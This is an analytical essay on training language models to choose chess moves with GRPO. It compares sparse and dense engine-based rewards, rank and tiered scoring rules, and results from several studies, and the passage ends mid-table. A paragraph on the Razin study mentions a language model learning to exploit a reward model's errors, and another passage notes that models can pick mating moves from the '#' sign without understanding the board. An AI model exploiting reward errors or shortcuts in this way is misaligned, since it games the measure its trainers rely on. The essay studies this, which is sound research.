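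Removing the division can also hurt training when a reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time and GRPO without the division 0% of the time, although their accuracy was nearly the same (30.2% and 29.3%). The division probably enlarged the small format differences enough for the model to learn from them.

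The dense reward changes how much format matters. In the group that misses the solution, a format bonus that six of the eight answers earn would account for only about 5% of the variance in rewards, if format is unrelated to move quality. In the won position, it would account for almost 99%. So when the moves are nearly equal, format can account for most of the variance under the dense reward, as it can under the sparse one.

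Yan and colleagues point out that combining rewards can also suppress a correct answer. If all eight answers give the right move and only one misses the bonus for English, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. With the sparse reward, the two bonuses together can never make a wrong move score higher than the right one. With the dense reward, a wrong move worth 0.90 in English (1.10 with bonuses) scores higher than the right move worth 0.95 in another language (1.05). Yan and colleagues avoid such conflicts by letting correctness alone decide the sign of the advantage, while the other rewards affect only its size. A trainer can also change the baseline so that a failed answer never gets a positive advantage.

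### When grading leaves the best move unchanged

A trainer might prefer to reward the change in winning chances that a move causes. If $V(s)$ is the value of the position before the move, the reward becomes $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is zero for a perfect move and negative for a mistake. In GRPO this makes no difference. All the answers in a group start from the same position, so subtracting $V(s)$ lowers every reward and the group's mean by the same amount:

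$$\big(Q(s,a_i)-V(s)\big)-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\big(Q(s,a_j)-V(s)\big)=Q(s,a_i)-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}Q(s,a_j).$$

The standard deviation doesn't change either, so the advantages are identical. But this no longer holds if some answers receive a fixed score. For example, if an illegal move scores 0, it gets the same score as a certain loss under $Q$, but the same score as the best move under $Q-V$.

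Replacing the sparse reward with $Q$ itself is a bigger change, and the classic result on adding intermediate rewards safely doesn't cover it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one can add a reward of the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to each step without changing which policies are optimal. $\Phi$, the *potential*, is any function of the state, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards count less. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, what remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on anything the learner does. Wang notes that the theorem requires a potential that doesn't depend on the policy, a condition that a reward for the model's own predictions violates.

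In complete chess games, the value network's estimate of each position could serve as a potential for reward shaping, alongside a reward for the result. In the puzzle task, the episode ends after one move, so the shaping term is the same for every move and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. A dense reward of $Q(s,a)$ differs between moves, so it is a new objective and needs a justification other than potential-based shaping.

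That justification is simple if $Q$ is exact. The best move has the highest score by definition, so a model that maximises the dense reward always plays it. An approximate $Q$ also works if no score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ and the best move leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, because the best move still has the highest score. For example, if the solution is worth 0.95 and the runner-up 0.50, errors of up to 0.22 don't change which move scores highest. Puzzles often have gaps this large, but in ordinary positions the best few moves may differ by a percentage point or two.

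Whether Stockfish's score for a move is exact also depends on who plays the rest of the game. Stockfish scores a move as if strong play will follow. A model that would soon blunder in the resulting complications might win more games with a simpler, lower-scoring move.

Ties are another exception. If two moves score the same, both get the same dense reward, but only the one in the answer key gets the sparse reward. All forced mates share one label in the value network's training data, so a model that plays a slower mate could get nearly the full dense reward and still fail the puzzle.

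Even when both rewards are highest for the same move, they can rank models differently if the models don't always find that move. For example, a model that always plays a move worth 0.50 has an average dense reward of 0.50 but solves no puzzles. A model that finds the solution, worth 0.95, in 40% of its answers and otherwise plays moves worth 0.10 averages only 0.44. Since training stops long before models play perfectly, the dense reward can be higher for the model that solves fewer puzzles.

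### The optimum under a KL penalty

For one prompt, the objective with the KL penalty is to choose probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

Since the probabilities must add up to one, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ has to equal the same constant at the maximum. This means that $r(a)-\beta\log\big(\pi(a)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\big)$ is the same for every action, and therefore

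$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{b}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}.$$

The sparse reward multiplies the odds of the reference move against any other move by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the wrong moves in their original proportions. If the original model gave a blunder more probability than a decent alternative, the trained model does too. The dense reward also shifts probability among the wrong moves, because it scales each move's probability in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the move's reward.

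The weaker the penalty, the more a small gap matters. With the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, a gap of 0.01 raises the odds of the better move by a factor of 1.28, and a gap of 0.45 raises them by a factor of about 77,000. With the 0.001 that Hwang and colleagues use, a gap of 0.01 raises them by a factor of about 22,000, so the penalty does almost nothing to limit the effect of small errors in the scores.

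Standard GRPO doesn't maximise exactly this objective. It divides the reward term, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, so the effective coefficient is roughly $\beta\sigma$. In the won position, where $\sigma$ is 0.005, this makes the penalty a further 200 times weaker relative to the reward. GRPO also averages the penalty over tokens, and a run may stop far short of any optimum. The formula is therefore more reliable for the direction in which training pushes the model than for the final model.

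Leaving format aside, both rewards depend only on the final move, so two answers that end in the same move get the same factor $e^{r/\beta}$, even if the reasoning is sound in one and poor in the other. At the optimum, the model plays good moves more often, but the reasoning that accompanies any particular move has the same distribution as before training. Training could still change the reasoning as a whole, because some ways of reasoning lead to good moves more often than others.

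### Reward variance and the speed of learning

An accurate scorer can still be a poor source of rewards if it gives nearly the same score to everything the model is likely to produce. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over answers that the current model samples for a prompt. Averaged over the training prompts, the variance at the start of training sets a minimum for the time $t_\gamma$ that the expected reward needs to rise by an amount $\gamma$:

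$$t_\gamma \ \ge\ C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the reward used in training and to any other measure of quality, including the true one. The proof first shows that a low variance makes the gradient small for any model that produces its probabilities with a softmax, then shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly.

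The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, infinitely small training steps and exact gradients. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, and GRPO also rescales each group. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, and that which of two rewards is better can depend on the initial model. Both results also assume a separate logit for every possible answer.

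The proof of the last result uses two sparse rewards, each of which scores one target answer high and all others equally low. Learning is fast if the initial model already gives the target a reasonable probability, and arbitrarily slow if that probability is close enough to zero. By this argument, a sparse reward could work for a model that already finds many solutions but fail for a weaker one.

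In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on general instructions. A strong reward model served as the true reward, and they trained five imperfect reward models to approximate it. They also shrank the true reward a thousandfold for half of the prompts, which produced a reward that still ranked every pair of answers correctly but had little variance. The language model improved much more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward than with less accurate rewards that had more variance. For roughly the first pass through the training prompts, training on an imperfect reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect reward model levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

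Across these rewards, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the early increase in the training reward and 0.83 with the early increase in the true reward. The second correlation was only 0.41 in a repetition with a 1-billion-parameter model. Variance and accuracy combined predicted the true reward better, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.89, though each correlation was computed from only a handful of reward functions.

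Razin and colleagues used the leave-one-out method (RLOO) for most of their experiments and repeated one comparison with GRPO. RLOO uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline. Its advantage equals Dr. GRPO's up to a constant factor and isn't divided by the standard deviation. The researchers warn that multiplying the rewards to increase their variance also increases the noise in the estimated gradient, and in preliminary tests doing so didn't change the pattern. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a multiplication of this kind, with a different factor for each group.

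In chess, the theorem gives the dense reward a smaller advantage than the silent groups suggest. The variance of a sparse reward is $p(1-p)$, or 0.054 at the 3B model's match rate. If the model's other answers are spread evenly over the eight scores in the table's first group, the variance of the dense reward is 0.058, almost the same. But much of the dense variance is present in every group, while the sparse variance comes entirely from occasional successes. In a position that the model never solves, the sparse variance is zero and the dense variance is still 0.033.

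Later in training, the sparse reward's variance can become the larger of the two. If the model has settled on the 0.50 move and finds the solution in only 2% of its answers, the sparse variance is 0.020 and the dense variance is 0.004. This difference doesn't affect the advantages in standard GRPO, where a group containing only those two moves gets identical advantages under both rewards. Under Dr. GRPO, the dense reward's advantages would be 45% as large as the sparse reward's.

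## The chess experiment that compared the two rewards directly

In July 2025, Hwang and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn chess from a sparse reward when only some groups of answers provide a signal. The advantage formula can't answer this because it only shows how often a group has no signal. They trained the same models with each reward and kept the other settings the same.

### Set-up

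The three models were Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, and Llama3.1-8B, from Meta. The number at the end of each name is the approximate parameter count in billions. All three were *base* models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Hwang and colleagues chose base models because most earlier work on improving reasoning with reinforcement learning had also started from them. In a side experiment, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B did consistently better than the base version.

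The training positions came from Lichess puzzles rated between 200 and 2800. Each run went through the dataset of 19,200 positions once, in 150 updates of 128 positions each. The model wrote eight answers per position, or 153,600 in all. A run took about 14 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors.

Hwang and colleagues tested on 10,000 other Lichess puzzles from the collection that Ruoss and colleagues assembled. The test requires playing the entire solution, which is much harder than finding one move. For example, if each puzzle takes two moves and the model finds each move independently with the same probability, it has to find the right move 52% of the time to solve 27% of the puzzles.

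They also fine-tuned models to imitate the best moves, which allowed a comparison with ordinary supervised learning.

### Results

With the sparse reward, only Qwen2.5-7B learned to solve puzzles, while Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B failed completely. All three models learned from the dense reward. It generally led to higher puzzle accuracy than the sparse reward, and it also beat supervised fine-tuning on the best moves. Hwang and colleagues claim only that dense rewards "often" did better.

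The successful runs all levelled off at about 25–30% of puzzles solved, far below the 95.4% solved by the value network that evaluated their moves. Rewarding a move's rank instead of its predicted chance of winning led to a similar final level.

With 10,000 test puzzles, the choice of puzzles adds an uncertainty of about one percentage point either way. Variation between training runs is harder to judge because the table of training settings lists no random seeds or repeated runs. When the outcome is all or nothing, a single run is weak evidence, since a run that collapses with one seed might succeed with another. Repeating the six sparse and dense runs two more times would have taken about 670 processor-hours. Two different models failed with sparse rewards, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation but doesn't establish how often sparse runs fail.

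### What the trained models wrote

Hwang and colleagues print a sample answer for each combination of model and reward. These six answers are too few to measure the quality of the reasoning, but some of the differences between them are obvious.

After sparse training, Llama3.1-8B produced hundreds of unrelated words, including Denver, Kentucky and Snapchat. Between the answer tags, where the checker expects a single move, it wrote another long string of words beginning with Nxg2, a knight capture, although it was playing White and White had no knight. The sparse-trained Qwen2.5-3B wrote vague phrases about pawn pressure and didn't compare any moves. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which did learn from the sparse reward, wrote odd prose about a "yellow shade player" before choosing a legal knight capture.

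The two Qwen models wrote more orderly answers after dense training. The 3B model copied almost the whole list of legal moves, discussed three queen moves and chose Qg7#, which is checkmate. It apparently didn't understand why the move was good, because it called it "direct but risky". It also wrote that the black king was in the centre of the board, when it was in the corner.

In the position described earlier, where White can take an undefended rook with Qxd4, the dense-trained 7B model went through the listed moves in groups. It put that capture among the "more defensive moves" and played Qxd5, which wins a pawn but lets Black take the queen. Llama3.1-8B wrote a short, muddled paragraph and chose a bishop check, although its knight could have captured Black's undefended queen.

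The prompt asked the models to consider the opponent's likely replies, but none of the three samples from dense-reward training shows the model working out a reply to any move.

### Possible causes of the failed sparse runs

A lack of successful answers may not fully explain the failures. A model that chose at random among 30 legal moves would find the reference move once in 30 attempts on average. The formula for informative groups gives about a 24% chance that a group of eight would contain both a success and a failure, or roughly 30 of the 128 groups in each update. A base model could do worse than this if it often failed to put a legal move between the tags. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's better results fit that explanation, since Hwang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models also followed the format better.

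Another possible cause is the *entropy bonus* in the training settings. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and a bonus for entropy keeps the model trying different things. In a group with equal rewards, only this bonus and the KL penalty affect the update. Let $\alpha$ be the coefficient of the bonus and $\beta$ the coefficient of the penalty. For each token taken separately, the two terms balance when the probability of token $v$ satisfies

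$$\pi(v)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Hwang and colleagues set both coefficients to 0.001, so the exponent is 1/2. This is equivalent to sampling from the original model at a temperature of 2. If the original model gave one token a probability of 90% and divided the other 10% equally among 1,000 tokens, the favourite would fall to about 9%. Text sampled this way soon becomes nonsense, much like the Llama sample. (GRPO's usual estimate of the KL penalty has a different gradient, but the balance it leads to is also far more random than the original model.)

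The entropy bonus is small, but it pushes every token in the same general direction, while the sparse reward gives only occasional, noisy corrections. The dense reward provides a competing signal in almost every group. If this explanation is right, part of the dense reward's advantage came from keeping the text coherent, and a sparse reward might do better without the bonus. A sparse-reward run with the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ set to zero would test this. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero in their later chess experiments, but none of those experiments trained with a sparse reward.

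### What the puzzle test measures

The test should favour the sparse reward, if it favours either, because both the sparse reward and puzzle accuracy give credit only for the reference move. A model trained with the dense reward could, in principle, learn to replace terrible moves with mediocre ones without raising its puzzle accuracy. The dense reward's better results are therefore more convincing than they would have been on a test of average move quality.

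Such a test would still have been useful, because it could show whether the models were choosing decent alternatives or blundering in the 70% or more of puzzles that they failed. Decent alternatives would suggest that the dense reward had led the models to settle for mediocre moves. But this can't be the only reason for the plateau, since Qwen2.5-7B also levelled off under the sparse reward, which gives no credit for a mediocre move.

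Puzzles are also an unusual sample of chess positions. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on puzzles with a binary reward. Tang and colleagues chose puzzles because they have one best move and the alternatives are significantly worse. In such positions, a reward of 1 for the best move and 0 for everything else is a reasonable approximation of how good the moves are. In a quiet position with five almost equal moves, the same rule treats four good moves as failures. The dense reward avoids this mistake, but its ranking of the five moves may mostly reflect the value network's errors. Hwang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which problem is worse. Tang and colleagues expect that training for positions with several reasonable moves will require a different reward.

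Skill at puzzles also doesn't fully carry over to complete games. Zhang and colleagues used dense rewards to train one set of models on a fixed collection of positions and another on positions from games against Stockfish. The models trained on the fixed collection solved more puzzles, while those trained on game positions had a lower average centipawn loss in complete games. A reward that works better on puzzles might therefore not work better in full games, where a model also has to handle the positions that result from its own mistakes.

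### Check and mate signs in the move list

Every prompt in the main experiment lists the legal moves in SAN, which marks check with a plus sign and mate with a hash sign. A model can therefore solve a mate-in-one puzzle by choosing the move with the hash sign, without understanding the board. It can find the last move of longer mating puzzles the same way. SAN also marks captures with an x, which UCI doesn't.

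Hwang and colleagues compared SAN and UCI notation by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on each with the dense reward. The models learned with SAN but did much worse with UCI. The researchers suspect that SAN is more common in the models' pretraining text, so the models know it better. The other possible explanation is SAN's signs, which led Zhang and colleagues to choose UCI. Either would make the models do better with SAN, so we can't tell from this comparison which is right.

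Another experiment by Hwang and colleagues gives a little evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. They replaced the FEN string with the game's moves so far, written in the standard format for chess records (PGN), and also tried giving the model both. All the versions did about equally well. Chess records are common on the internet, so one might expect familiarity to help here too. But a move record doesn't show the current board directly, and that disadvantage could have cancelled out the benefit.

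A better test would keep SAN but delete the plus and hash signs. If the models still learned well, familiarity would be the more likely explanation. The 3B model chose the mating move Qg7# while describing it as a risk, which suggests that the hash sign matters. But we can't tell from one sample how often this happens.

Models could see the signs under both rewards, so the signs don't by themselves explain why the dense reward did better. If anything, they should help the sparse reward, because a move with a hash sign wins the game at once and will usually be the reference move. They also make the 25–30% plateau harder to interpret, since it may partly reflect how well a model reads punctuation. Zhang and colleagues found that models can learn from dense rewards in UCI as well, but their models had advantages over those of Hwang and colleagues, including instruction tuning and about five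 times as many training positions.

Tang and colleagues also use UCI, but for different reasons. In SAN, B can mean a bishop while b means a column of the board, and extra signs such as + and # complicate automatic checking. If a checker compares strings literally, a model that answers Qg7 instead of Qg7# gets no credit for finding mate. Hwang and colleagues' prompt could encourage such an answer, because it asks for only the moving piece and the destination square and gives examples without plus or hash signs.

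### Imitating the scores without reinforcement learning

Hwang and colleagues describe their dense reward as a form of *knowledge distillation*, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In ordinary distillation the student imitates those outputs directly. For chess, a trainer could turn the value network's scores for all legal moves into probabilities,

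$$q_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_\theta(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_\theta(s,b)/\tau}},$$

and train the language model to match them by minimising

$$L=-\sum_a q_\tau(a\mid s)\,\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the target favours the best move. Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the language model gives to move $a$. The comparison in the paper doesn't include this kind of training:

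| Training method | Evaluator supplies only the best move | Evaluator supplies scores for moves |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Supervised fine-tuning; worse than dense GRPO | Not tested |
| GRPO | Sparse reward; failed for two of three models | Dense reward; generally the best |

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, dense GRPO uses reinforcement learning and has access to the scores of moves other than the best. Either difference could explain its better results. Ruoss and colleagues' tournament among their small chess networks suggests that the scores alone can matter a great deal, but the result may not hold for language models.

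Distillation would also use more of the value network's scores. With about 30 legal moves per position, the dataset contains around 576,000 scores. GRPO uses at most eight per position, or 153,600 in all, and fewer when several answers choose the same move. Distillation can also teach a good move that the model has not yet sampled. Both are practical advantages when scoring every move takes little compute.

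GRPO has the advantage that it can adjust the reasoning before the move. The loss above trains only the choice of move, so the reasoning would have to come from elsewhere or be left out. A distillation run would show whether the reasoning is worth the extra computation. If a model that answered immediately solved more than 30% of the puzzles, the plateau would be due more to a weakness in the GRPO set-up than to a limit on what the language model could learn from the value network.

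### Later chess studies

Hwang and colleagues released their code as Chess-R1, and Zhang and colleagues followed much of the set-up, including the prompt. Their study is the closest to a replication, but it covers only the dense reward. Zhang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of the two Qwen models on 100,000 positions, took the scores from Stockfish, and gave illegal or unreadable moves a fixed penalty.

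Dense GRPO again beat supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models in this study learned from the original models' own answers, after the researchers discarded every answer with the wrong move. This left 45,806 examples for the 3B model and 71,181 for the 7B model. The method resembles a single round of training with a sparse reward, because it reinforces correct answers and ignores the others. But its examples are fixed, whereas GRPO generates new answers as the model improves. The result is therefore only indirect evidence against the sparse reward.

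The same study also suggests that ordinary GRPO with dense rewards doesn't teach a small model everything it can learn, and that the model still needs to find good moves. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that checks whether any of the eight answers contains the best move. If none does, it removes the moves already tried from the list of allowed moves and samples eight new answers, for up to four rounds. With the same total budget of sampled answers, this method outperformed ordinary GRPO for both model sizes, and the 3B model trained with it outperformed the 7B model trained with ordinary GRPO.

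Tang and colleagues read the original experiment more pessimistically, writing that reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement in chess because language models start with too little chess ability. That fairly describes the two failed sparse runs, but they overlook the dense runs, which reached 25–30% without prior fine-tuning on chess.

Their own results show that a sparse reward can work with a better starting point. They began with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved almost no puzzles. For about 39,600 puzzles, Stockfish supplied the solutions and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote short explanations that led to them. Supervised fine-tuning on these explanations raised the model's accuracy on the first move to 40.9%. Reinforcement learning with a binary reward then raised it to 45.5% with standard GRPO and 48.1% with a modified version that skips groups whose answers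 all get the same reward.

The test had only 900 puzzles, so the gain from standard GRPO is about two standard errors and the larger gain about three. Even so, training did not collapse as it had in the earlier sparse runs. At an accuracy of 40.9%, up to 98% of groups of eight would contain both right and wrong answers, so the dense reward's main advantage would largely disappear. Tang and colleagues used groups of 32 and no entropy bonus, which should also have helped.

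Other researchers have since combined a cold start with reinforcement learning. Dionisopoulos and colleagues got their strongest chess results by first fine-tuning a model to predict the best move, which Hwang and colleagues had treated as an alternative to reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement learning then produced reasoning inconsistent with the chosen move. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves instead gave comparable playing strength, with reasoning that matched the move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies GRPO with an even stricter sparse reward, which is 1 only if the model plays every move of the solution correctly. Its models, which have 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learn from human Lichess games and then go through supervised fine-tuning, so they have seen far more chess than the base models in the original comparison.

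Tang and colleagues showed that a sparse reward can improve a fine-tuned model that already solves many puzzles. They didn't also train that model with an engine's scores, so their results don't show whether a dense reward would have improved it more.

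## Experiments on how to score sub-optimal moves

Giving partial credit for sub-optimal moves requires a rule for how much reward each move gets. Researchers working on chess and Go have tried several rules, and the same mistake can get nearly the full reward under one rule and only a small part of it under another.

### The scoring rules

Some evaluators estimate three probabilities for each move: $p_W$ for a win, $p_D$ for a draw and $p_L$ for a loss. Zhang and colleagues take these from Stockfish and build three rewards from them:

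$$r_{\text{win}}=p_W,\qquad r_{\text{exp}}=p_W+\tfrac12\,p_D,\qquad r_{\text{rank}}=1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}(a)-1}{L-1}.$$

$L$ is the number of legal moves, and $\mathrm{rank}(a)$ is the position of move $a$ when all legal moves are sorted by expected score, with the best move ranked 1.

"Win rate" means different things in different studies. Hwang and colleagues use the term for the value network's output, which is closer to an expected score. Under Zhang and colleagues' win-rate reward, a guaranteed draw receives zero reward. The distinction hardly matters in Go, where the usual rules prevent ties by adding half a point to one side's total.

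A simpler rule gives full credit for any of the best $k$ moves:

$$r_{\text{top-}k}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{rank}(a)\le k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $k=1$ this is the sparse reward, if the reference move is the evaluator's first choice. *ChessArena* uses $k=3$ and adds smaller rewards for correct format and for legality:

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}+0.3\,r_{\text{legal}}+0.6\,r_{\text{top-}3}.$$

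The most elaborate rule comes from Go. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained a language model called LoGos on positions for which KataGo had listed ten candidate moves and their win rates. LoGos has to name a move and also estimate its win rate. Let $w$ be KataGo's win rate for the chosen move, $w^*$ its win rate for the best move and $\hat w$ the language model's estimate. With $h(x)=10x/(1+10x)$, the reward is

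$$r=\begin{cases}
1-0.1\,h(|\hat w-w|) & \text{best move}\\
0.8-0.1\,h(|\hat w-w|)-0.2\,h(w^*-w) & \text{ranks 2 and 3}\\
0.6-0.1\,h(|\hat w-w|)-0.2\,h(w^*-w) & \text{ranks 4 to 10}\\
0.1 & \text{any other answer in the right format}\\
0 & \text{wrong format.}
\end{cases}$$

The function $h$ rises steeply at first and then flattens. A loss of 10 percentage points already incurs half of the maximum penalty.

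Suppose the best move has a win rate of 55%, and LoGos plays the third-best move, which has a win rate of 52%, but estimates it at 60%. The estimate is off by 0.08, which lowers the reward by $0.1\times0.8/1.8=0.044$. The move's win rate is 0.03 below the best move's, which subtracts another $0.2\times0.3/1.3=0.046$. The reward is $0.8-0.044-0.046=0.71$. With an exact estimate, it would have been 0.75.

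A move's tier affects its reward more than its win rate does. With exact estimates, a fourth-best move at 51.5% would earn 0.55, so a difference of half a percentage point lowers the reward by 0.2 when it crosses a tier boundary. If the third-best move had a win rate of only 5%, it would still earn 0.63. A move in a higher tier always earns more than a move in a lower tier in the same position, however inaccurate the estimate. Within a tier, an accurate estimate can make up for a slightly worse move.

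Illegal moves need a separate scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues give every illegal or unreadable answer a fixed negative score, $-P$, under all three of their rewards. In *ChessArena*, a correctly formatted illegal move earns only the 0.1 for format. The printed formula for LoGos has no term for legality, so an illegal move in the right format would earn 0.1, the same as a legal move outside the top ten.

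### One position under every rule

The next table applies these rules to six of the 21 legal moves in an invented chess position. For the LoGos column, the expected score replaces KataGo's win rate, and the language model's estimates are assumed to be exact.

| Move, with its rank | Win / draw / loss (%) | Win rate | Expected score | Rank | Top 1 | Top 3 | LoGos | *ChessArena* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
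| A, 1st | 70 / 25 / 5 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B, 2nd | 66 / 28 / 6 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| C, 3rd | 10 / 88 / 2 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| D, 4th | 30 / 10 / 60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.4 |
| E, 11th | 2 / 20 / 78 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| F, 21st | 0 / 2 / 98 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
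| Illegal | – | $-P$ | $-P$ | $-P$ | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

C almost always draws, while D wins more often but usually loses. D has a higher win-rate reward than C (0.30 versus 0.10) but a lower expected score (0.35 versus 0.54). C is the better move if a draw is worth half a win, but a player who needs a win would choose D.

Move B is nearly as good as A, yet the top-1 rule gives it no reward. Move C gives up most of the winning chances, but the rank rule reduces its reward by only 0.10 and the top-3 rule doesn't reduce it at all.

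GRPO doesn't use these scores directly, so their effect on training is easier to see from the advantages. Suppose a group of eight answers contains A once, C, D and E twice each, and F once:

| Move | Win rate | Expected score | Rank | Top 1 | Top 3 | LoGos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.29 | +1.84 | +1.00 | +2.65 | +1.29 | +1.85 |
| C (twice) | −0.42 | +0.72 | +0.68 | −0.38 | +1.29 | +0.71 |
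| D (twice) | +0.48 | −0.03 | +0.52 | −0.38 | −0.77 | 0.00 |
| E (twice) | −0.78 | −0.93 | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.77 | −1.09 |
| F | −0.87 | −1.36 | −2.20 | −0.38 | −0.77 | −1.09 |

The win-rate reward makes the drawing move less likely and the move that loses 60% of the time more likely. The rank reward also reinforces D, because D ranks fourth out of 21. The rank reward mainly suppresses the worst move, and it reinforces the best move less than any other rule does. The LoGos reward and the expected score use different formulas but give A, C and D nearly the same advantages.

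*ChessArena* has no column here because its advantages would equal those of the top-3 rule. Its extra rewards and the weight of 0.6 cancel out when all eight answers are legal and correctly formatted.

A large penalty for illegal moves shrinks the differences in advantage between legal moves. Suppose an illegal move replaces one of the two E's, and the reward is the expected score. Lowering the illegal move's score from 0 to −1 raises the advantage of the losing move F from −1.22 to −0.40, and that of D from +0.03 to +0.26. With an extremely large penalty, all seven legal moves would get +0.38, and the model would learn only to play legally from that group. But under the win-rate reward, a score of 0 gives an illegal move the same reward as a certain draw.

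### Value against rank in chess

Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with the value network's scores and again with the moves' normalised ranks. They print the rank reward as

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{rank}(a)-1}{L-1},$$

where rank 1 is the move with the highest win rate. Taken literally, this gives the best move 0 and the worst move 1. It is probably a misprint for the formula with the scale reversed, since a model rewarded for playing the worst move would hardly have matched the puzzle accuracy of one rewarded for good moves.

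For Qwen2.5-7B, the rank reward sped up learning at first, but the value reward caught up. For Llama3.1-8B, the value reward was better throughout training. Hwang and colleagues describe the final results as similar for both models.

Ranks could speed up early learning because they preserve differences among bad moves. Early in training, a group might contain one decent move worth 0.50 and seven bad ones worth between 0.00 and 0.05. With the value reward, the decent move gets nearly all the positive advantage, and the seven bad moves get almost equal negative ones. With the rank reward, the seven bad moves could score anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so the model also learns which of them are worse. But Llama3.1-8B didn't show this benefit. There is also only one curve per model and reward, so the early difference could be chance.

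Zhang and colleagues found a clearer difference. They trained with GRPO on their fixed set of 100,000 positions, changing only the reward, and tested on 10,000 puzzles. The expected score gave the strongest learning curve of the three rewards, so they used it in all their later experiments.

Moves like C and D have a limited role in the comparison between expected score and win rate. Stockfish derives the probabilities of a win, draw and loss from its evaluation, with a correction for the stage of the game. Both rewards rise with the evaluation, so they rank the moves in a position almost identically. Cases like C and D would be more common with an evaluator that predicts these probabilities separately.

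The two rewards space the moves differently. On Stockfish's scale, the chance of winning is close to zero both in a level position and when a pawn down, but the expected score is about 0.50 in a level position and 0.25 when a pawn down. A win-rate reward therefore hardly distinguishes a move that holds the draw from one that loses half the time. When a group doesn't contain the solution, such distinctions may be the only training signal it provides. This could explain the weaker curve for the win-rate reward, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

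Zhang and colleagues' result for ranks seems to conflict with that of Hwang and colleagues, whose two rewards ended up level. Unreliable ranks are an unlikely cause, because Zhang and colleagues took theirs from Stockfish, whereas Hwang and colleagues used the value network, which often disagrees with Stockfish about the order of moves. The length of training is a more likely cause, because Zhang and colleagues trained on about five times as many positions, so an early benefit from ranks would have had more time to disappear. Their models were also instruction-tuned, read moves in UCI notation and had to find only one move per puzzle, and any of these differences could matter.

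Ranks also have two practical disadvantages. To compute them, a trainer must score every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, while the value reward needs at most eight scores per group. Ranks also give different rewards to equally good moves. Zhang and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, so if 15 of 30 moves lose with certainty, those 15 get rewards ranging from 0 to 0.48.

### Rank rewards that paid for legal moves

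*ChessArena* reports the worst result for a rank reward. Its researchers started from a version of Qwen3-8B that they had already fine-tuned on chess. They trained it once with the top-3 rule and once with a continuous reward of $1-\mathrm{rank}/L$, plus 0.1 for correct format. The test measured how often the model chose a legal move and how often it chose one of Stockfish's top three. It also compared the win rate after the model's move with the average over all legal moves. In this version of the test, the prompt listed the legal moves:

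| Model | Legal moves | Top-3 moves | Win rate relative to the average move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 100.0% | 14.8% | −1.1% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 96.9% | 23.4% | +15.1% |
| Top-3 reward | 92.9% | 40.2% | +41.1% |
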